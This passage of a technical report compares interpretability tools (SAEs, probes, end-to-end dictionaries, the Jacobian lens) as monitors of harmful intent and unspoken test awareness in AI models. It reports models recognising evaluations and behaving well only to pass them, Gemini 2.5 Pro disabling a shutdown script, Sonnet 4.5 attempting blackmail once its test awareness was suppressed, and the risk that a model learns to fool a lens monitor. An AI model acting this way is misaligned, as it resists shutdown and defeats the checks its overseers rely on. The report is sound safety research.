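Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure and think a mixture of them is likely. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many entries to express it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. A dictionary may also represent misleading clues as well as it represents genuine ones, so choosing a few entries would not protect against the misleading ones. Better SAE training could fix badly learned entries, but it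 would not make harmful intent a simpler concept.

Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But their results agree across different tasks, and Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can still be impractical if its target is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would find 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. An overseer would need a second check on everything it flagged. Neither study tested a target this rare. Even in the most imbalanced datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the rarer class made up at least 5% of the examples.

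### Steering against a known problem

An overseer who can name a feature may also want to steer the model with it, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting one, to change its behaviour. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines on both. Smith and colleagues cite its steering results as one reason they expect less of SAEs.

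*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic that involves this report's running example. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The feature therefore had output relevance as well as oversight relevance in this model.

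Nanda and colleagues add that SAEs did not beat this simple steering method, although researchers had worked hard on SAEs partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. The fix was only partial, so 8% is not necessarily the rate at which the model would misbehave if it never suspected a test.

### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Probes need labels, and SAEs need a lot of training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) searched the existing MLP neurons of open models for detectors that need neither. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a researcher can examine what makes the neuron fire and what it contributes to the output.

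The researchers used either an AI agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search to find neurons for a particular target. The search drew on the passages that activated each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and a readout of its contribution to the output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

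Reading a neuron's output can reveal things that a description of its inputs leaves out. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" in contexts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. An overseer who chose this neuron to detect password cracking might get false alarms from questions about the Bible.

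Neurons are therefore a sensible first attempt when an overseer can name a risk but has no labelled examples. Building a detector from them takes no additional training, so dictionaries have a smaller role. But harmful text is relatively easy to search for. A model's hidden intention might have no typical wording, and automated descriptions might never mention it.

### Finding problems in the data

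Defenders of dictionaries can accept all these results but object that they concern detection, while the main strength of SAEs is discovery. The objection is sound, and the detection studies contain some evidence for it.

Smith and colleagues took their first harmful and harmless prompts from two different collections. One of the SAE entries that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in formatting before comparing the methods. The dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

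Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an entry that responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an entry for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the official labels, and many of the sentences where it did really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the official labels. On those sentences, the single SAE entry was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

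That last result is an advantage for a dictionary. The SAE learned its entries without seeing the labels, so mistakes in the labels could not affect them, whereas a probe trained on those labels partly learns to reproduce the mistakes. However, the two methods were about equally accurate over the whole set of corrected labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could have revealed both problems. When they ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most to punctuation. But by then they already knew what to look for, and they note that a probe identifies only the most important pattern, whereas a dictionary separates many. If full stops had been the third most important difference between the human and AI texts, the probe alone might have missed this.

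Other methods also compete with dictionaries at discovery. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models by comparing the models' neurons with those of the originals. Natural language autoencoders did better than an SAE in the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Even if detection benchmarks are unfair to SAEs, it does not follow that SAEs are the best tool for discovery.

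### Whether better dictionaries would close the gap

Another reply is that current SAEs have fixable faults. One is feature absorption, in which a narrow entry takes over some cases from a broader one. The broader entry then fails to activate on those cases, which makes it an unreliable detector. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a December 2024 design that seems to reduce absorption substantially.

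The evidence so far supports this reply only modestly. Kantamneni and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the eight designs they compared, and the newer designs as a group did not significantly improve detection. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary with random directions detected concepts almost as well as a fully trained one, which also gives little reason to expect much from better training.

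How the probe is built might matter more than the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. Those SAE probes used every entry in the dictionary, combined information from many tokens and recorded only whether each entry was active. The ordinary probes used a single token. The same kind of unequal comparison had inflated the SAE results on longer texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that recording only whether entries were active made no significant difference.

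Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. In their experiment, further training on chat data improved detection more clearly than design changes did in the other study, so an overseer who wants to build detectors from a dictionary should probably start by choosing its training text carefully.

### What a probe learns from its labels

Probes have a serious weakness of their own, because a probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples. Suppose that all the harmful prompts in a training set are instructions and all the harmless ones are questions. Let t be the direction for harmful intent and f the direction for the format of an instruction, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. If harmful prompts extend a distance a along t and b along f, and harmless prompts extend along neither, then subtracting the average harmless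 activation from the average harmful one gives the probe

w = at + bf

A harmful question then scores a², while a harmless instruction scores b². If format affects the activation more than intent does (b > a), the probe ranks the harmless instruction as more dangerous. A test set built the same way would not reveal this, because the probe would separate its harmful and harmless examples perfectly.

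The remedy is to use the same mix of instructions and questions in the harmful and harmless prompts. The format then cancels out of the difference, leaving w = at. Smith and colleagues did something like this when they standardised the formatting of their prompts and added difficult examples of both kinds. But researchers can balance only the clues they know about, and some are easy to miss. For example, Devbunova found that probes for test awareness respond mainly to the format of benchmarks.

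Gaps in the labels cause a similar problem. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on real strategic deception.

A dictionary can help here even if its entries aren't part of the detector. An overseer can use it to look for differences between the two groups of examples, correct the data, and then train a dense probe. Smith and colleagues used their SAEs in roughly this way.

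### How laboratories have changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its research on SAEs in 2025, partly because of these results. That December, Nanda and colleagues explained what they thought had gone wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but could not tell from a lower error what an SAE could do. They learned far more by testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

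The team now starts with a concrete task that stands in for a safety goal and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and training probes. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to study its activations.

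Nanda and colleagues still call SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but they advise that a researcher with "a clear thing to study" will do better by building a dataset for it. One commenter objected that planning research this way draws people away from deep scientific work, whose uses nobody can predict. The team accepted that this might be true and said that some of the field should continue such work. The team's change of course was a judgement about how best to spend researchers' time, so it adds little to the evidence from the experiments.

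Probes also need less computation than SAEs, which is another reason to prefer them for routine monitoring. A linear probe multiplies each activation by one vector, while a full SAE multiplies it by one vector for every dictionary entry, or 131,072 vectors for one of the dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used. Smith and colleagues expect that linear probes could already monitor frontier models with little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers built probes that can detect this signal in real time and at large scale.

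Anthropic's interpretability team has also begun to give more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. Its aims now include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

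One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing number of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computer systems. Investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

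Misalignment that a model does not mention is a known risk, but it is hard to label. An overseer cannot label examples from the model's written reasoning if that reasoning omits what the probe should detect. Researchers can instead train models to have a hidden objective, as in the auditing game, or label activations by whether the model later did something visibly wrong. But a probe trained on artificial cases may learn what makes them artificial, and one trained on visible misconduct may miss a model that has not yet acted on its intentions.

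## Objectives that combine reconstruction with effects or labels

Researchers have tried to overcome the limits of probes and reconstruction dictionaries by adding terms to the reconstruction loss or replacing it. The new objectives use the model's output, the computation inside its layers, or labels. Each objective changes which features are worth including, and therefore how likely the method is to include a "this is a test" feature that the model represents but does not act on.

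### Keeping the model's output the same

In end-to-end training, the SAE learns while it sits inside the language model.

1. The SAE reconstructs the activation at one layer.
2. The researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation and run the remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Training adjusts the SAE to lower

   KL(ŷ, y) + λ||z||₁

Here y is the original model's probability distribution for the next token, and ŷ is the distribution it gives when the reconstruction replaces the activation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. No term compares the activation with its reconstruction.

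*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small. It compared dictionaries from the middle of the network that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training goal | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
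| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end dictionary needed well under half as many active entries as the ordinary one. Enlarging the ordinary dictionary or doubling its training text did not noticeably close the gap. Much of what an ordinary dictionary captures therefore seems to matter little for predicting the next token.

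The end-to-end dictionary matched the output, but it left the activations in every later layer much further from the originals than an ordinary SAE did, so the model may have reached the same predictions by a different computation. The dictionary's entries also varied a great deal between training runs with different random seeds, so an overseer who found a worrying entry could not assume that a second run would contain it.

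Braun and colleagues dealt with this by adding the reconstruction error at later layers:

KL(ŷ, y) + λ||z||₁ + β Σₖ ||x̂ₖ − xₖ||²

The sum runs over the layers after the SAE, xₖ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation there when the SAE is in place. Training with this objective produced the dictionary in the table's last row. Its errors in the last few layers were almost the same as an ordinary SAE's, and different seeds gave similar entries. It was less prone to feature splitting. For example, the ordinary dictionary had separate entries for "by" in "goes by", "led by" and "stop by", while the new one had entries that responded to "by" in many contexts.

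Both versions reward output relevance, but the term for later layers can also give some reward to a feature that the output does not depend on. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so a feature present in the middle usually persists for several layers, and leaving it out causes an error at each one. Braun and colleagues list as a possible drawback that this term may bring back features that affect the output less. That would be an advantage for an overseer, although the reward again depends on the feature's frequency and size.

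One of their results shows how the reward can fail. Near the end of the network, the dictionary with the later-layer term reconstructed the activations' first principal component poorly at every position after the first token. Replacing this component with values from other texts hardly changed the output, and changed it less than replacing any other of the 30 leading components. The ordinary dictionary had hundreds of entries that pointed partly away from this direction, so dropping it made the new dictionary cleaner, much as Delisle and Tan's bypass did. But an unused "this is a test" direction could disappear in the same way, and the prediction loss would not reveal it. The weight β was also 50 times smaller here than at the earlier layers, so a larger weight might have kept the direction.

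End-to-end training took between 2 and 3.5 times as long as ordinary training in these experiments. The slowdown can be much greater on large models, because every training step must run the layers after the SAE.

### Cheaper ways to use the output

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction alone for most of the run and brought in the output only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this final stage was

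½[||x − x̂||² + α KL(ŷ, y)]

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. For each batch of text, Karvonen set α to the ratio of the reconstruction error to the KL divergence, so the two terms always contributed equally. This avoids having to find a suitable weight by trial and error, which matters because the ratio ranged from about 50 to 1,000 across models and layers.

The final stage removed 20% to 50% of the damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B it generally did as well as full end-to-end training in about half the time, but it did worse when the SAE could use only 20 entries per token. A correction to the SAE that used only two directions gave more than half the benefit, and combining several kinds of correction added little, so the improvement may not come from better features. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs learn meaningful features but share an error that is easy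 to fix.

This makes the large advantage of end-to-end dictionaries weaker evidence that reconstruction finds the wrong features. It also means that an unused feature, such as "this is a test", will probably stay in the dictionary if the first stage has learned an entry for it, because the short final stage still penalises reconstruction errors and has little time to remove the entry. If the first stage missed the feature, the final stage gives no new reason to add it.

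Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept reconstruction as the loss but changed which entries the SAE may use. They had found that the size of a change to an activation was only weakly related to its effect on prediction, which could vary a thousandfold with the direction of the change. Their SAE is a top-k SAE that ranks each entry by

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · ∇L|)

where zᵢ is the entry's strength and dᵢ is its direction in the dictionary. The vector ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, which gives the effect of a small change to the activation in any direction. The SAE keeps the k entries with the highest scores and uses their ordinary strengths to reconstruct the activation.

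In GPT-2 small, the entries were better for steering than those of an ordinary top-k SAE. Adding an entry's direction to the activations raised the probability of its associated words more than five times as much, on average, and disturbed other words less. The gain came mainly from having fewer entries with no effect, since the strongest entries in both kinds of dictionary were about equally strong.

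This method strongly disfavors unused features, even though its loss contains only reconstruction error. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000. An entry with strength 3 and no effect on the prediction would then score 3, while an entry with strength 0.1 and a slope of 0.001 would score 10.1. An entry for an unused "this is a test" feature would almost never be among the k chosen, so the SAE could not use it to reduce the error. The method also needs a backward pass through the later layers to compute the gradient, so routine monitoring takes more compute than with an ordinary SAE.

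### Describing the computation

A transcoder, the sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, usually imitates an MLP layer. With x as the layer's input and m(x) as its output, training lowers

||m(x) − Dz(x)||² + λ||z(x)||₁

A transcoder's encoder turns the layer's input x into a sparse code, and its dictionary directions describe the layer's output. Each dictionary entry links a condition on the input to a contribution to the output, whereas an SAE's entry only describes what is present at one point in the model. Researchers can connect the entries of transcoders at different layers to trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers.

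A transcoder's objective rewards relevance to one layer's computation, so the transcoder can learn features that the model never uses. Suppose an MLP layer combines several clues and writes a "this is a test" feature into the residual stream. The feature is then part of the layer's output, m(x), so predicting it reduces the transcoder's error even if no later layer reads it. A later layer's m(x) contains the feature only if that layer writes it again, so an analyst may need transcoders at many layers and would still miss a feature that attention had assembled. The squared error also favours common and large features, as it does in an SAE.

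The Apollo researchers also seem right to doubt that a basic transcoder can find x², because each entry rises in a straight line above its threshold, so it takes several entries to follow a curve.

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple components Pᴄ and looks for a division in which each input needs only a few of them. In one version, stochastic parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), a small network estimates how important each component is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, and lowers a loss of the form

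||W − Σ Pᴄ||² + β₁ (change in output) + β₂ Σ gᴄᵖ

where gᴄ is the importance of component c and p is a constant. The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second penalises the method for calling a component unimportant when the output depends on it, and the third keeps the number of important components small.

The components describe what the model does, which helps with the Apollo researchers' complaint that SAEs describe the data. But importance here means relevance to the output. If some weights compute "this is a test" and nothing uses the result, training can give them an importance of zero on every input. The components must add up to W, so these weights are still included somewhere, but the loss doesn't reward separating them from other unused weights. The method also needs much more computation than an SAE, and the 2025 experiments used small artificial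 networks.

### Reading an activation by what it could make the model say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the directions that would make a model more likely to output a particular word, now or later in the text, without reconstructing activations.

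1. For an activation x at one layer, they calculate how a small change would alter the final-layer activation at the same token and at each later token. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. They average the Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. To read an activation, they calculate Jx and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores form the readout.

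Apart from a rescaling, a token's score is u·Jx, where u is the vector the model uses to score that token at the end. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) multiplies u by the transpose of J (and by a learned scaling) to get the corresponding direction in the space of x, which is much like a probe for the word.

Training an end-to-end dictionary rewards a feature for its effect on the text in which it occurs. The lens instead averages the effect that a direction would have across many contexts, whether or not the feature was present in any of them, so the result doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs or on its typical size. A model that recognises a test without acting on it might still be ready to say "test" if asked, in which case the lens could detect the recognition. This kind of relevance lies between output relevance and oversight relevance, because it depends on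 what the model could say in other circumstances.

Averaging can also hide a feature's effects. Suppose increasing a feature raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the feature affects the score in every context.

A more obvious method would be to fit the linear map that best predicts the final activation from the present one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains how the two are related. In the simplest case, x is Gaussian with covariance Σ and the final activation is a function F(x). A result known as Stein's lemma then gives

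Cov(F(x), x) = J Σ

The regression map is Cov(F(x), x)Σ⁻¹, which in this case equals J. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two methods differ in practice. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, suggests why the difference matters. Regression predicts what the last layer will probably contain when the activation represents basketball, including whatever later layers usually work out from basketball. The Jacobian measures what a little more "basketball" would change, which stays closer to what the activation contains now.

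### Tests of the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the readout included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the "spider" direction was not just encoding the answer "8".

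The team then compared the lens with an ordinary probe. For each of 90 questions, they found the probe direction for the unspoken step and split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions. This is some of the best evidence that variance can be a poor predictor of effect in a modern model.

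This does not show that the remainder is unimportant. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right length although no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the team asked for the length.

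A model can therefore act on information that the lens does not reveal. End-to-end training has the opposite problem. The lens may find a "this is a test" feature that has no effect on the present answer, as long as the model could report it. But it may miss a habit of behaving well in tests if that habit works without any reportable thought. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens.

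The lens takes little compute. The reviewer's team reproduced many of the findings on an open Qwen model using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. The lens's main limitation is that it can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two words, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The readouts can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor readouts. It recovered the unstated steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

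### Unspoken test awareness

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to an evaluation that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the prompt. After the team removed the directions for these and related words from the activations, the share of responses stating that the model was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180.

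The reviewer thinks the effect is probably real but considers the experiment confounded. Removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write words like "fake", and not writing that it is in a test may itself change the model's behavior. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of unspoken recognition from the effect of written recognition.

For a broader measure, the team scored activations by how strongly the lens linked them to "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. In transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, the score separated positions where natural language autoencoders had found unspoken test awareness from other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. When researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the average score fell in all 11, and the drop was statistically significant in 8. The agreement between the lens and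 the autoencoders is encouraging, but they could share mistakes, and neither can establish whether the model suspected a test on a particular prompt.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model for which they had such an answer. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to print the symbol in its answer without mentioning tests in its reasoning. How often it printed the symbol depended strongly on what it was told. On one set of harmful requests, it did so 5% of the time by default, 94% of the time when the prompt described an evaluation, and never when the prompt denied that there was one.

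The team then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. They tested probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all three on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
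|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Test-awareness prompts (EvalAwareBench) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Test-awareness prompts (Triggers) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The results for reasoning questions are hard to interpret because a prompt's first word alone, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. No method was consistently good on the remaining sets. The lens had the highest median, 0.72, but this was the best of 22 ways of reading it, and the readout based on Anthropic's word list had a median of 0.53.

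This is a serious result for anyone hoping to monitor test awareness now, especially since the setting was fairly easy. The model's belief depended on conspicuous clues and affected its output through the symbol. However, the symbol is an imperfect label because it tracked exam-style clues that the original model also noticed, but not suspicions about why someone was making a request. The special training may also have changed how the model represents tests. If so, methods built on the original model would do worse on this model than on an ordinary one.

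### Adding labels

Labels are the most direct way to make a dictionary serve an overseer's question, because researchers choose them to match the question. In a supervised dictionary, the labels decide which entries are active, and training learns only the directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such dictionaries for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Each name in each role, and each order of the names, has its own direction. Training chooses the directions to lower the average of

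||x − b − Σᵢ dᵢ||²

where b is a constant vector and the dᵢ are the directions for the properties of the sentence at hand.

The team used these dictionaries as a standard for judging ordinary SAEs. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but changing those features controlled the model's answers less well than changing the supervised ones. They also observed what they call occlusion, in which a concept that matters for the answer gets no clear entries because another concept is slightly larger in the activations. A rare or faint "this is a test" feature could be occluded in the same way.

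With only one yes-or-no label, a supervised dictionary reduces to a difference of averages, like the probe that Heidari and colleagues built. Reconstruction becomes useful when there are several labels. Suppose that activations have the form

x = b + yu + fv

where y is 1 for a test and f is 1 for the format of a benchmark, and that 90% of the tests but only 10% of the other prompts have this format. Subtracting the averages gives u + 0.8v, a mixture of the two. A dictionary with labels for both properties can recover u and v separately, because the tests without the format and the ordinary prompts with it reveal the difference. Like balancing the examples, this works only for clues that somebody has noticed.

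A partly supervised SAE keeps most of its entries free and uses labels for only a few:

||x − Dz||² + λ||z||₁ + γ C(z₁, y)

Here C is the error in predicting the label y from the reserved entry z₁. The added term does not depend on how large the feature is in the activations or on whether the model acts on it. Researchers can also make a rare property as common as they like by adding labelled examples. Of the objectives in this section, only this kind can directly reward an entry for representing an unused "this is a test" feature because the overseer cares about it. For detection alone, though, it has no clear advantage over a probe trained on the same labels, and the added term does not help find a dangerous feature that nobody has named.

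Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a loss of a similar form, but with the model's own choices in place of human labels. They studied a small transformer that plays a game in which it sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape, and the model has to work out which from the moves that the game accepts. The researchers trained an SAE to lower

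||x − Dz||² + β||z||₁ + 0.1||G(z) − ℓ||²

where ℓ is the list of scores that the model gave to its possible actions and G is a linear map that predicts this list from the sparse code.

Some entries had clear meanings. One was active mainly at the start of a game, when the model put a circle in bucket 1. This move was right about half the time, as expected of a guess made before the model knew the rule. The targets come from the model itself, so collecting them takes no extra work, but training on them favors information relevant to the model's output. If the model had noticed that it was in a test but played the same way, the action term would not have encouraged the entries to represent this. The published scores are for the combined loss, so they do not isolate the action term's contribution.

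### When the training goal is also the test

A natural objection to several of these methods is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers trained these methods on a quantity and then judged them by it. End-to-end dictionaries, for example, do best when judged by how little they damage the model's predictions, and their training minimises something close to that damage.

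Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is reasonable if the output is what we want to explain, but their own results show its limits. The purely end-to-end dictionary scored excellently, but its activations took a different path through the network and its entries changed with the random seed. Olmo and colleagues add that the entries of end-to-end dictionaries seem to influence the output less than those of ordinary SAEs. They cite a suggestion by Lee and Heimersheim that such dictionaries succeed by using parts of activation space that the model's activations do not normally occupy.

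Karvonen evaluated the short final training stage on SAEBench, a collection of tests that the training did not target. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the stage made single dictionary entries better at detecting known concepts and at changing one fact without changing others, but it made the SAEs worse at removing a misleading clue from a classifier. Less damage to the model's predictions therefore did not reliably mean a more useful dictionary.

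The SAE of Tan and colleagues has a similar problem. The entries chosen for a given bucket covered every decision involving that bucket, but the SAE had learned to predict the action, which includes the bucket. When at least one of those entries was active, the model was choosing that bucket only about half the time.

The Jacobian lens has no training target of this kind, but by definition it finds directions that make words more likely. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it would be surprising if adding these directions had no effect on words. The spider experiment is more convincing because the lens direction was for an animal and the answer was a number. Independent comparisons are less favorable. A commenter on the review used the lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for simply counting words in the transcript, and the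 difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The reviewer also considers the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

Goodhart's law could become a greater problem if developers train models with the lens in mind. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the readouts. Removing the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the words and the better behaviour did go together. But this training works by changing what the model would say about itself, which is also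 what the lens measures. A later model might learn to produce the right words in its readouts without behaving better, so an overseer who saw "honestly" there would need to check the model with a test that wasn't used in training.
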